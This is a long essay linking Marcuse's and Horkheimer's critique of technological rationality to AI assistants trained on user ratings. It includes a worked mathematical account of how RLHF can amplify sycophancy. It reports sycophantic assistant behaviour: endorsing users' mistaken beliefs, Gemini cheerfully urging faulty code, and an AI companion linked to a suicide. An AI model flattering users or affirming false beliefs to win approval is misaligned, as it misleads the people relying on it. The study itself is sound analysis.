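# Technological rationality and the absorption of critique into agreeable AI assistants

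## What are instrumental reason and technological rationality?

Instrumental reason is reason that finds efficient means to given ends without judging the ends. An engineer uses it to work out how to run a factory at the lowest cost, without asking whether the factory should exist. Technological rationality is a narrower term, which the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) used for a habit of thought in which being rational means adjusting to the requirements of the existing technical and economic system. Both ideas belong to the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, a loose group of mostly Jewish German philosophers and social scientists whose best-known members were Marcuse, Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) and Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969).

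The group formed around the Institute for Social Research, which dates from 1923. Horkheimer became its director a few years later. Its members began as Marxists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), Marx had expected workers in advanced industrial countries to make a revolution, but German workers showed little interest in one and would soon embrace fascism. The Nazis closed the Institute, and Horkheimer re-established it in New York in 1934. To explain what Marx had not foreseen, its members drew on Freud's psychology and on the sociologist Max Weber, who had described how means-end calculation spreads through modern life through bureaucracy, eroding freedom and meaning. Horkheimer thought that this spread had also changed what people mean by "reason".

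### Means and ends

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer wrote that an ordinary man, asked what reason is, will answer that reasonable things are useful things. Horkheimer called this subjective reason, the capacity to classify, infer and deduce, which a person applies to purposes he takes more or less for granted. If he considers these purposes at all, he asks only whether they serve his own preservation or that of his community.

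Objective reason is the older conception, and Horkheimer found it in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. These philosophers held that the world has a rational order, which includes social institutions and the relations between classes, and that people can judge a life by its harmony with that order. They thought reason consisted mainly of choosing ends, with calculation a small but necessary part.

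The difference appears when people disagree about what to aim at. Suppose a town council has to decide whether to drain a marsh for a business park. If all the councillors want jobs, an expert can tell them which plan yields the most jobs for the money. If one of them thinks the marsh is worth keeping for its own sake, subjective reason cannot settle the disagreement. Horkheimer argues that, on the subjective view, reason can compare two aims only when both serve a third, which makes them means rather than ends. The councillors can vote or bargain, but on this view neither side can be mistaken about what is worth having.

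Horkheimer thought that reason itself had brought this about. The critical thinking that discredited superstition went on, by the same methods, to discredit the belief that any aim is reasonable in itself. Justice, equality, happiness and tolerance are still aims, and some are written into constitutions, but they no longer have the backing of reason. Saying that freedom is better than oppression comes to sound like saying that red is more beautiful than blue. In his political example, powerful economic groups find it useful to abolish majority rule. Someone for whom reason is calculation can warn them that the plan may go badly for them, but has no rational objection if it is likely to go well.

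This argument from consequences proves less than Horkheimer wanted. It shows that the subjective view has harmful consequences, not that it is false. A person may detest dictatorship and organise against it without calling his detestation a finding of reason. Bertrand Russell held roughly this position. He denied that ethical judgements can be true in the way factual ones can, but insisted that he would still see horrible things as horrible. Horkheimer called this "the courage of inconsistency", and meant it partly as praise. Regret for the older systems does not make them true again, and anyone who wants reason to judge ends must still say where the standard comes from.

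This critique became known as the critique of "instrumental reason." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* notes that the later German edition of the book carried the phrase in its title. In the original, Horkheimer described two aspects of subjective reason. It is formal, meaning it has no content of its own, and therefore instrumental, meaning it serves whatever content somebody else supplies.

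### Enlightenment and the culture industry

Horkheimer and Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) together in American exile during the war. They said they wanted to find out why humanity was sinking into barbarism when it had the means to enter a truly human state. By "enlightenment" they meant the advance of thought in general, from Homer onwards, which they thought aimed to free people from fear by making them masters of nature.

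They argue that to master nature, people have to treat it as calculable, seeing things as interchangeable specimens and distrusting whatever doesn't fit a formula. Those who control production treat human beings the same way, and people learn to treat themselves that way too, judging themselves successes or failures by how well they fit their function. Having rejected gods and spirits because they are neither calculable nor useful, people reject the idea of human rights on the same grounds. A way of thinking that was meant to free people becomes a means of ruling them, because reason is reduced to a tool for making other tools, which serve whoever is in a position to use them.

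The book illustrates this with Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song traps anyone who hears it. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row, and has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen. The plan works perfectly as a way to get the ship past safely, but the crew never learn that the song is beautiful, and Odysseus, who hears its beauty, cannot act on it.

Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's next generation, objected that if all reason is corrupt, Horkheimer and Adorno could not use reason to show that it is. He said they needed to leave at least one rational standard intact. In their preface, they promise a positive concept of enlightenment, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many critics have wondered what it was supposed to be. Habermas's objection is a serious one against the book's history of reason as a whole, but it does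 much less to weaken a more modest claim in the book about how one industry treats its customers.

The culture industry made films, radio programmes and magazines. Horkheimer and Adorno chose that name because "mass culture" would have suggested something that the masses made for themselves. In the chapter *The Culture Industry* (1944), they argued that its products look different but are nearly the same underneath. They wrote that even a child can see that the difference between a Chrysler and a General Motors car is an illusion, and that the same is true of films by Warner Brothers and Metro Goldwyn Mayer. Companies sort the public by income on coloured charts and make something for every group, which gives customers the "freedom to choose what is always the same".

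The studios replied to this, with some justice, that they gave people what they wanted. Adorno and Horkheimer conceded that the American film industry had expanded shortly before the First World War by attending to the public's needs, as measured by box-office receipts. But they argued that the industry shapes those needs over time. It offers a narrow range of films, audiences learn to expect them and pay for them, and the studios treat the receipts as proof of demand. Seeing through the advertisements doesn't help people much, since they feel compelled to buy the products anyway.

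This is a plausible account of how demand forms, though for film the chapter illustrates it more than it tests it. The chapter discusses hit songs, cartoons and Donald Duck, but gives no evidence of what audiences would have chosen from a wider range. Walter Benjamin, a member of the same circle, hoped that the same cinema would make culture more democratic.

### The motorist and the map

A few years earlier, Marcuse (1941) had approached the matter through everyday conduct in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*. He begins with the individual as political thinkers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries imagined him. This person works out the standards he will live by through his own thinking, and no outside authority may override them. Because his society is not yet rational, he is bound to be at odds with it. Marcuse thought such a person needed an economy in which his work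 was largely his own. Mechanised industry took away this independence. Competition favoured the firms with the most machinery, weaker competitors fell under their control, and merit at work came to mean performing well a task that someone else had set.

Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant place. He picks his route from a highway map, on which towns, lakes and mountains appear as obstacles to go round. Signs give him instructions and point out the scenery, and there is convenient parking where the view is widest. Giant advertisements prompt him to stop for a drink. Others have done his thinking for him, and Marcuse concedes that this is "perhaps for the better". All of it is for the driver's benefit, safety and comfort, and "he receives what he wants". A man who insisted on finding his own way across country would arrive late or not at all, and other people would think him a crank.

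The example is awkward because nobody deceives or compels the driver, and each direction he follows is good advice. He also makes real choices between roads. But he never has occasion to consider why the road runs where it does, or who decided that the countryside should be something to drive through. Marcuse described the efficient individual in the same way, as someone free to select the best means to a goal "which he did not set".

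Marcuse called this "compliant efficiency" and thought it perfectly illustrated technological rationality. The driver is efficient because he reaches his destination with less trouble than he would by any other route. He is compliant because the map supplied the standards by which his trip counts as a success. He does not feel this compliance as a loss, because his own good sense recommended it. Marcuse found the same pattern in scientific management, the engineer Frederick Taylor's system for organising factory work by exact measurement. According to the exposition Marcuse quotes, a code of laws will replace the boss's opinion in settling every workman's protest. A workman can then complain that the managers have misapplied the code, but if he objects to the code itself, he seems unreasonable, as if he were disputing arithmetic.

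Marcuse contrasted technological rationality with critical rationality, in which people judge a society by its own unfulfilled principles and possibilities. They compare the principles of autonomy that modern society declared self-evident with how that society has put them into practice, and use those same principles to condemn injustice. For example, a driver looking for the quickest way around a traffic jam is thinking technologically, but he begins to think critically if he asks why a country that promises everyone freedom of movement has made movement depend on owning a car.

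Critical rationality also assumes less than Horkheimer's objective reason. The critic can judge a society by the gap between what it professes and what it does, without believing in a rational order of the universe. But such a critic has less to say against a society that professes bad principles or gives up its good ones, which is the case that worried Horkheimer when he imagined the powerful abolishing majority rule.

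Marcuse did not draw a sharp line between the two kinds of rationality. He said that many truths belong to both and that a truth can move from one to the other. Criticism can lose its force this way. The doctrine of inalienable rights, for example, began as a criticism of power, but people later used it to defend the concentration of power.

Marcuse distinguished technics, the apparatus of industry, transport and communication, from technology, the whole social process that includes the people who direct the apparatus and those who serve it. He did not blame technics itself, which he thought could promote either liberty or authoritarianism. Nazi Germany had shown how an extremely efficient economy could serve terror, but the same efficiency might one day reduce the hours people spend on necessary work. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, find no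 nostalgia for a pre-technological past in the Frankfurt School's texts. By about 1960, however, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse*, he denied that technics is neutral, because every actual machine comes into being within some set of social purposes. On that later view, one has to ask what a device's makers built it to do as well as how people use it.

### Assistants that people rate

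An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to answer people's requests in conversation and offered as a product. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Prediction alone does not make it useful in conversation, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train the model further. Much of this further training is preference training, which adjusts the model to produce the answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rate higher.

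In a common version, raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Training takes far more judgements than people could supply one by one, so the developers use the recorded choices to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answer raters will prefer. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. A high score is a prediction that raters would approve of an answer. It need not mean that the answer is merely pleasant, because raters usually work to written instructions that may put accuracy before charm.

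Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts or good judgement support. An assistant is sycophantic if it drops a correct answer because the user sounds sure of a wrong one, or if it praises a hopeless business plan. Agreement is not itself a fault, since users are often right. Cases are hard when there is nothing to check the answer against, such as when a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother.

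The user of an AI assistant is in a similar position to Marcuse's motorist. He brings an end, the assistant supplies the means quickly and politely, and he gets what he wants. But a highway is the same for every driver, whereas an assistant fits its answer to the person asking, which might make compliance even more comfortable. Unlike a highway, an assistant will also explain the case against such technology to anyone who asks. Whether that is enough depends on what social criticism means. Here it means a judgement that an institution or a practice is wrong, as distinct from a judgement about one person's conduct or beliefs. Can a system built to satisfy its users also criticise, in that sense, the society it serves?

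## How could a satisfying assistant silence criticism of society?

Marcuse thought that a society can disarm its critics without forbidding them to speak. In this process, the absorption of critique, institutions take up the criticism aimed at them, repeat it and sometimes reward it, and it loses its power to change them. Marcuse first described this in the 1941 essay that includes the motorist example, and in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he extended it to the whole of an affluent society. He was writing about trade unions, paperbacks and television, so applying the idea to AI assistants means working out which parts carry over.

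### Criticism in other hands

Marcuse's 1941 account starts with ideas about capitalism that had once belonged only to the European labour movement but that its enemies were now using too. Fascists attacked "Jewish capitalism" and "Western plutocracy", which hid who was really fighting whom. They offered German industrialists an economic analysis in the materialist style, which presented fascism as the last resort for imperial expansion. Elsewhere the borrowing was milder. Business groups turned the critique of capitalism against rival business groups, governments used it to expose monopolies, and newspaper columnists and speakers at manufacturers' associations passed it on.

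Each borrower took the idea out of context and publicised it widely, and people heard it so often that it merged with everything else they knew. Marcuse took this familiarity as a sign of indifference. He held that a critical idea stays true only while it guides people towards the possibilities it describes. This is a strange view of truth, because a firm that exploits its workers does so whichever magazine reports it. His claim makes better sense if it is about an idea's power to move people to act, since a statement can remain true and well known after it has lost that power.

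One of Marcuse's cases can be read another way. On the ordinary view, a government that uses the critique of monopoly against monopolists has listened to that critique. Marcuse counted this as a loss, presumably because the idea now served a contest inside the existing economy, but a reformer would call it a partial success. Much of the disagreement about absorption is over whether a limited reform weakens a criticism or partly fulfils it.

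Organisations, like ideas, can be absorbed into the system they oppose. Marcuse wrote that large parts of the opposition had joined the apparatus "without losing the title of the opposition". He quoted the economist Thorstein Veblen, who said shortly after the First World War that the American Federation of Labor had become a business with a vested interest of its own, keeping prices up and supply down. Marcuse attributed this change to the workers' situation rather than to treachery. Workers who faced giant firms could press their interests only through large organisations, so their groups grew into mass parties run by bureaucracies, and organisational success came to outweigh the original aims. Their members came to want a larger share of the existing order instead of a new one. He concluded that critical rationality can develop fully only in groups that do not model themselves on the apparatus,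 a condition that a company selling an assistant by subscription does not meet.

### Satisfaction in place of prohibition

By 1964 Marcuse thought the opposition had shrunk further, because society now had so much to give. As living standards rise, refusing the system looks socially useless, and more so if a person would lose money or position by refusing. Criticism narrows to a choice between policies that all leave the system in place. Marcuse called this way of life good, much better than before, and said that it worked against deeper change for that very reason. In *La teoría crítica de la tecnología y la emancipación posible*, Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla describes the same effect in arguments about technology, where people easily dismiss the Luddites and other doubters by pointing to the overwhelming success of modern science.

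Marcuse's term "one-dimensional thought" describes a habit of mind in which ideas that reach beyond the existing order are "either repelled or reduced to terms of this universe", meaning the universe of established speech and action. He related this habit to operationalism, which he illustrated with the physicist P. W. Bridgman's account of length. Bridgman argued that to know what length is, we need only know the operations by which we measure it. This rule is sensible in physics, but as a general habit it filters out ideas that can't be measured. Suppose a warehouse worker says that her job is degrading. No instrument measures degradation, so a manager with this habit can dismiss her remark as meaningless or replace it with something he can measure, such as the length of her breaks. She may get a longer break, but her judgement about the job is dropped without anyone arguing against it.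 Operational translation is a form of this reduction that restates a general complaint about society as one person's particular, treatable case. Marcuse's main example was a study of workers' complaints at the Hawthorne factory.

Marcuse saw something similar in the arts. He thought that older works had drawn their force from their distance from business and daily routine, and that easy access removed that distance. Conservatives of his day mocked people who objected to Bach as background music in the kitchen, or to Marx and Baudelaire in the drugstore, and said these things only showed that more people were educated. Marcuse agreed that more people were, and said it was good that almost anyone could have the fine arts by turning a knob. But he argued that books that contradicted one another, and the society that sold them, now stood side by side and disturbed nobody. He later developed this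 idea under the name "repressive tolerance".

Marcuse's best example is Flaubert's Madame Bovary, whose unhappiness in the small town of Yonville ends in her death. He wrote that it was fatal because there was no psychoanalyst to treat her, and that she would have rejected one as part of the order that was destroying her. A later society has psychoanalysts and has "solved" her problem. Most people would prefer that she live, but Marcuse argues that curing her also removes a reason to criticize Yonville.

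Marcuse explained the change with the term "repressive desublimation", adapted from Freud. In Freud's theory, sublimation turns a forbidden desire into something society accepts, such as a poem. Marcuse thought that sublimation preserves people's awareness of what they have given up, which is why the great love stories read as protests against the world that thwarts the lovers. In desublimation, society lifts the prohibition and satisfies the desire directly. Desublimation is repressive when it reconciles people to the society that provides the satisfaction. Marcuse's main example was sexual freedom. Sex had become more open in novels, in advertising and at the office, but he thought it had also shrunk to a localised pleasure that threatened no one. He described the effect as "satisfaction in a way which generates submission and weakens the rationality of protest".

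Marcuse's use of Freud is the weakest part of the book. He supports it with comparisons, such as one between lovers in a meadow and lovers in a car. His theory counts both a ban and its removal as repressive, so it needs some independent way to tell a liberating freedom from a pacifying one. A simpler version of the argument doesn't need Freud. Discomfort sometimes pushes people to look for its cause, and relief can stop them looking. For example, a man who has complained at length to a patient listener may feel less need to call his union the next day. Researchers could test whether this happens.

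Marcuse called the resulting state of mind the Happy Consciousness, in which people take the existing order to be reasonable because it keeps providing for them. People who trust the apparatus in this way also leave moral judgments to it. He illustrated this with a newsletter from the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, which described a war game called SAFE. Two teams bought weapons from menus on the wall, a director started wars without warning, and at the end the players sat down together for coffee and cake. The cosiness appalled Marcuse. He called the Happy Consciousness a thin surface over fear, frustration and disgust, and warned that the unhappiness underneath could feed a new fascism.

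Public language helped to discourage criticism. Some words had a fixed political meaning. In the West "free" meant the institutions of the Free World, and in the East it meant those of a communist regime, so anyone on either side who asked whether these institutions made people free seemed to be talking propaganda. Phrases such as "clean bomb" combined ideas that should seem contradictory. Abbreviations could also help, since "NATO" doesn't prompt anyone to ask why Greece and Turkey belong to a North Atlantic treaty.

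Marcuse also thought this language was falsely personal. Advertisers and officials spoke of "your" congressman and "your" favourite drugstore, and presented standard goods as "especially for you". He thought it mattered little whether people believed it, since the style led them to identify with their assigned roles anyway. In 1941 he had noted that firms attended to the "human side" of their employees, which gave workers a feeling of self-development while fitting them to jobs that others had designed. With an AI assistant, the personal address is no longer simply false. When a woman asks about her divorce, the answer is about her divorce, and nobody else receives quite the same one. But the measure of a good answer is still standard, and developers derived it from the pooled judgements of many raters, none of whom knew her.

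Marcuse claimed less than his tone suggests. He admitted that he had rarely given specific references, and said that he was projecting tendencies and offering "some hypotheses, nothing more". He suggested that the most telling evidence might come from an hour of television or AM radio on a couple of days. He also wavered over whether society could keep containing change. His mechanisms are therefore best treated as a list of things to look for.

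### The absorption thesis in five premises

According to the absorption thesis, training commercial assistants for user satisfaction structurally weakens their capacity for social criticism. No single author states the thesis in the form below, which is a reconstruction from Marcuse's mechanisms and the way companies train assistants.

1. Companies train assistants towards user approval and continued use.
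2. Approval falls when an assistant challenges its users or their institutions.
3. Trained assistants therefore avoid social criticism or turn it into advice for the individual.
4. People who rely on such assistants criticise their society less.
5. No change within a commercial product can alter this.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, training makes the assistant a weaker critic. Premise 4 extends the damage to the public. Premise 5 justifies the word "structurally", because without that premise the thesis describes a defect that a company could fix.

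Premise 1 combines approval and continued use, but a user may give a blunt answer a low rating and still return next week because it was right. A lawsuit discussed in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* contains a crude version of the premise. The company Nippon alleges that OpenAI intentionally programmed ChatGPT to keep people interacting so that it could collect training data, and that this aim shaped the legal help a woman received when she challenged a settlement. According to Stanford Law School, a United Nations scientific panel on AI described the general mechanism in the same way in July 2026. An aggrieved party's allegation is poor evidence of what a company intends, but the premise requires only that approval and use influence how the company trains its assistant or which version it releases, whether or not its intentions are bad.

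Premise 2 has a more serious weakness, because challenging a user is different from challenging an institution. A tenant may dislike hearing that she was rude to her landlord but be delighted to hear that landlords have too much power. An assistant trained only to agree with her would criticize landlords, and across millions of users it would produce roughly as much social criticism as they brought to it. A defender of the premise would have to add that most users are at ease with their institutions, or that raters prefer answers that stay out of politics. Marcuse would have said that most users are at ease, which is what he meant by the Happy Consciousness.

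Experience with social media suggests otherwise. In *Unidimensionalidad en el siglo XXI*, Della Torre (2024) argues that the digital culture industry can take over the role of the mass party in building a new fascism. In *The New Flesh*, a 2025 article on Marcuse and the internet in *Constelaciones*, Simpson and Sima count QAnon conspiracy theories and far-right mobilisation among the dangers of life online. If anger keeps people on a platform, a company that wants them to stay has a reason to show them things that make them angry. Marcuse could hardly call this anger contentment, but he could reply that it is borrowed criticism aimed at the wrong target, like the fascist slogans of 1941.

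The avoidance in premise 3 can occur even when the assistant gives helpful answers. Suppose a nurse writes that she sleeps badly because her hospital changes her shifts at a day's notice. The assistant replies with sympathy, a routine for sleeping in daylight and a draft of a polite email to her manager. Each suggestion is good, as each sign on the motorist's highway was good, but the assistant doesn't ask whether hospitals should be able to treat nurses like this. However, she seemed to be asking about sleep, and a friend might have answered in the same way. Such answers support the premise only if training on approval makes them more common.

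Marcuse's work offers awkward support for premise 4. He dismissed the objection that he overrated the power of the media as missing the point, because people come to radio and television already conditioned. This defends his picture of society, but if he is right, a researcher who finds little criticism among users of assistants cannot simply blame the assistants. A fair test would compare similar people with and without an assistant and record what those without one did instead, because a user who would otherwise have talked to her colleagues loses more than one who would have talked to nobody.

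No experiment can establish premise 5, though one counterexample could refute it. Marcuse later denied that technics is neutral, which gives the premise some support because it implies that putting a finished product to better use would come too late. Yet he also wrote in *One-Dimensional Man* that the power of the machine is only the stored-up power of human beings, and that a mechanised world of work could become the basis of a new freedom. He objected to the interests that decide what people build. Premise 5 therefore depends on the word "commercial", and anyone defending it has to show that selling an assistant rules out something that building one would still allow.

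### Critical theorists on chatbots

The few writers who apply critical theory to AI mostly argue from causes other than user approval. Della Torre finds it striking how few authors use the tradition even to study digital platforms, and *Critical Digital Theory* (2024) describes critical theory as slow to take up digital critique. Some of the existing work concerns harms other than the silencing of criticism. Güzeldere's master's thesis, *Critical theory of artificial intelligence* (2026), draws on Marcuse to argue that AI perpetuates domination through the exploitation of data, nature and labour. An assistant could contribute to this domination even if it criticised society in every answer.

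Hayner (2025), in *Maschinendämmerung*, draws on Horkheimer and Adorno's warning that thought might decline into reproducing what already exists, and reaches something like the conclusion of premise 3. He argues that language models rest entirely on existing data, which their statistical procedures can vary endlessly but never break out of. But existing texts include *Capital*, the speeches of abolitionists and many strike leaflets, so a model that only recombines old texts has plenty of criticism to draw on. Human critics learn from old texts too, so the argument would also rule out their criticism. Critical rationality, in Marcuse's sense, measures a society by principles it already professes, and any large collection of that society's writings will contain them.

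*AI Sprints* (Berry, 2025), an article on using language models in humanities research, contains an example closer to Marcuse's idea of reduction. Berry imagines a researcher who asks a model to sort interviews about precarious work into themes. The model might return "job insecurity", "financial stress", "wellbeing" or "work-life balance". Berry sees a danger in how sensible these sound. They may reflect the management reports and self-help books in the training data, and a researcher who adopts them uncritically loses sight of questions about capitalism and power. This would be operational translation applied to a whole set of interviews at once. However, the example is invented and does not record a real model's output. Berry also attributes the themes to the texts the model learned from, not to any pressure to please, so if he is right, the problem would remain even if a company stopped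 training on approval.

Berry does discuss pleasing elsewhere in the article, where he describes trying to build software with Google's Gemini. His approach could not work, but the model kept cheerfully recommending more and more faulty code, and its positive responses encouraged him to persist. He calls the general pattern the competence effect, in which a chatbot's confident manner hides a lack of ability. This is one user's experience with one program, and it concerns code rather than politics. But Berry points out that a bad analysis of society can go on looking plausible, unlike bad code, which fails visibly.

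Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026), in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, give premise 4 its most direct support, though they start from Habermas rather than Marcuse. Habermas separates instrumental action, in which people pursue a result, from communicative action, in which they try to understand one another and so build a common social world, the "lifeworld" of the title. Democracy depends on communicative action. Martineau and colleagues argue that a conversation with ChatGPT can only be instrumental. On their account, the model produces probable sentences without understanding them. Its assertions change over time, so nobody can trust it or treat it as sincere, and nobody can trace its biases, because it is not aware of the grounds for its judgements.

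Talking with a chatbot feels like conversation with a person, and Martineau and colleagues see two dangers in this imitation. First, as people use chatbots for more of what they do at work, in private and in public, they leave less room for conversations in which they might work out common values. Second, the imitation blurs the difference between talking with a chatbot and talking with a person. Their example is a romance with a chatbot, which is much easier than one with a person because users can tailor the partner to their preferences.

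The romance example is stronger than the general argument. Predicting likely words does not settle whether a program understands them, and an unreliable conversation partner, human or not, can still make a person think. The romance example, however, concerns satisfaction. A partner who never makes demands gives the user no practice in meeting them, and political argument needs people who are in the habit of justifying themselves to others. Martineau and colleagues infer this danger from Habermas's theory and the properties of the technology, so it still needs to be tested on users. They propose confining chatbots to clearly delimited instrumental uses. This is close to premise 5 because it leaves no place for an improved conversational product, but their reasons would apply equally to a free assistant run by a university.

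Monti writes in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that language models bring evaluative words into a community's exchanges, and so affect the words its members have for understanding themselves. Monti calls this a form of value capture and a risk of linguistic domination. This bears on premise 4 because people on double shifts who learn to speak of "burnout" and "resilience" instead of "exploitation" may criticise their employers less without having changed their minds.

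*Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (Berry, 2025) makes the more sweeping claim that AI is transforming "the very possibility of critical consciousness itself". In place of the false consciousness described by older critical theorists, Berry proposes "post-consciousness", in which the boundary between a person's own consciousness and a synthetic one becomes porous. One of his main examples is a scheme in which entrepreneurs use bots to generate music and other bots to stream it, then collect the payments. By one estimate, up to a tenth of all streams in 2021 may have come from artificial listening. The scheme shows that a cultural market can run without an audience, but it is little evidence of what happens to the judgement of a person who reads or listens.

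Followers of Marcuse disagree about premise 5. Simpson and Sima start from what he called eros, a broad need for connection with other people and with nature. They argue that the internet promises this connection and frustrates it, and one of their cases is a young man who became romantically attached to an AI companion and took his own life. In their view, an internet that served eros would have different owners and would help people meet in the physical world, and only a radically different social process could produce it. This argument applies premise 5 to the internet as a whole. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) draws on Marcuse's more hopeful view that people could redesign technology around other values, and brings critical theory into the design process. The project supports the claim that the technology is not the obstacle, but it does not refute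 premise 5, because a tool that freelancers help design for themselves differs from a product that a large company sells to everyone.

In a 1964 radio talk that Hayner quotes, Adorno said that the humane use of computers would be to relieve people's thinking enough to free it for knowledge not already implied in what they had put in.

Berry's practical advice for getting there is all for the user. He says researchers should name their theoretical framework before prompting a model, ask for several rival schemes, make the model explain its criteria and treat every output as provisional. He admits that they will still depend on corporate platforms, and that commercial incentives make some questions easier to pursue than others. The advice is sound for a sociologist, who has a framework to name, but the nurse with the changing shifts probably doesn't have one, and a helpful answer about sleep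 gives her no reason to look for one.

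## Why would training on user approval favour agreement?

Premise 1 of the absorption thesis is that companies train assistants towards user approval and continued use. The usual method of training on approval is public, and its mathematics is short. But users can approve of an answer that disagrees with them, so the premise matters to the thesis only if something in the training, or in the people who supply the ratings, makes an assistant more likely to agree.

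### From ratings to behaviour

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure before proposing a shortcut. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, and this starting model writes the pairs of answers that raters compare. To turn the raters' choices into something a computer can maximise, the developers assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the further one answer is ahead of another, the more often people choose it. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

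P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and exp is the exponential function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. Only the gap between the rewards matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. The developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

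They then train the assistant to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer is under the new model as under the starting model. The penalty helps because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers, so its scores are unreliable for text that looks very different. Without a penalty, the assistant may also settle on a single high-scoring answer. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given distance.

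The best trade-off has a simple form. For each answer, take its reward and subtract β times the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become. At the optimum this figure must be the same for every answer, because otherwise the model could do better by shifting a little probability from an answer with a low figure to one with a high figure. It follows that:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

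Suppose a user writes that poor people are poor because they don't work hard, and asks what the assistant thinks. The starting model is equally likely to agree or to object that many poor people work full time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the trained model agrees 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, so training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model agrees about 98% of the time.

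With β = 1, the model gives each answer about as often as raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, an objection that raters preferred in four of ten comparisons almost disappears, although no rater asked for that. A user who saw only the finished assistant might think its developers had forbidden the objection.

The formula applies equally to disagreement, however. If raters prefer the objection 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a model that objects 98% of the time. The bias towards agreement therefore comes from what people reward, not from optimisation itself.

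The result also depends on how often the starting model objects. If it objects in only 1% of answers and raters prefer the objection 60% of the time, training with β = 1 raises the rate to 1.5%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to about 37%. If it never objects, the rate stays at zero. Preference training therefore selects among things the model could already say, so the earlier stages of training are partly responsible for a dull assistant.

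Direct Preference Optimization, the method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the recorded choices. It requires less computation but optimises the same objective, so it does not solve the problem of biased ratings.

### Where the bias comes from

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generalise this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the procedure above). They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message signals. They prove that training increases it exactly when agreement and the factor exp(reward / β) are positively correlated across the starting model's own answers. For very light training, this happens when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

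Training on user approval can favour agreement because the reward is learned from raters' preferences. Each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one has a log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward favours agreement when the average of these log-odds over all pairings is above zero. The average can be below zero even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairings, because a strong preference for the correcting answer in one pairing can outweigh slight preferences for the agreeing answer in many others.

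The strength of the training can then determine whether the model agrees more or less. Suppose the starting model agrees in ten equally common wordings. Users prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that users prefer the correction 99% of the time. The average log-odds is slightly negative, so very light training makes the model agree a little less. Heavy training makes it agree far more, because the fawning wording all but disappears and the other nine become more common. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or correct, training with β = 0.1 again makes it agree about 98% of the time, almost never in the fawning wording that would have made users wary.

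Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average reward and fell on those where correcting answers did.

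The reversal in the worked example therefore happens in practice, although the reward favoured the correct answer on most of these prompts. But these questions had known answers that a conscientious rater could look up. A rater comparing two answers about whether a society treats its poor unjustly can't settle the question that way, and so has less evidence to weigh against the appeal of the more pleasant one.

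Shapira and colleagues describe a bias towards whatever stance the user has signalled, so it can operate on both sides of the same dispute. An assistant with this bias can agree both with a user who blames the poor and with one who blames employers. This matters for the absorption thesis because it gives a formal basis to the objection to premise 2, that an assistant trained to agree would criticise society about as much as its users do.

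Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would reward agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is true. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. They conjecture this but do not test it.

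*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that sycophancy is built into any training based on comparing answers. It argues that a person's real preferences depend on context in ways that a choice between two answers cannot record, while surface features such as agreement are still captured. If so, no amount of preference data can remove the problem. But the loss of information doesn't determine whether the resulting errors favour agreement, and the reward models that favoured correction on most prompts had also learned from comparisons. The argument therefore doesn't establish premise 5, that no change within a commercial product can help. It does show that preference data will always be an imperfect guide, which is a good reason to use other signals alongside it.

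Researchers also disagree about how much preference training changes sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after the user makes a claim. The same small shift in confidence will change the answer of a model that was barely confident but not of one that was nearly certain. According to the paper, the later stages of training change how firmly a model holds its answers far more than how far a user's claim moves it. The count of changed answers can therefore rise or fall without any change in deference.

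### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

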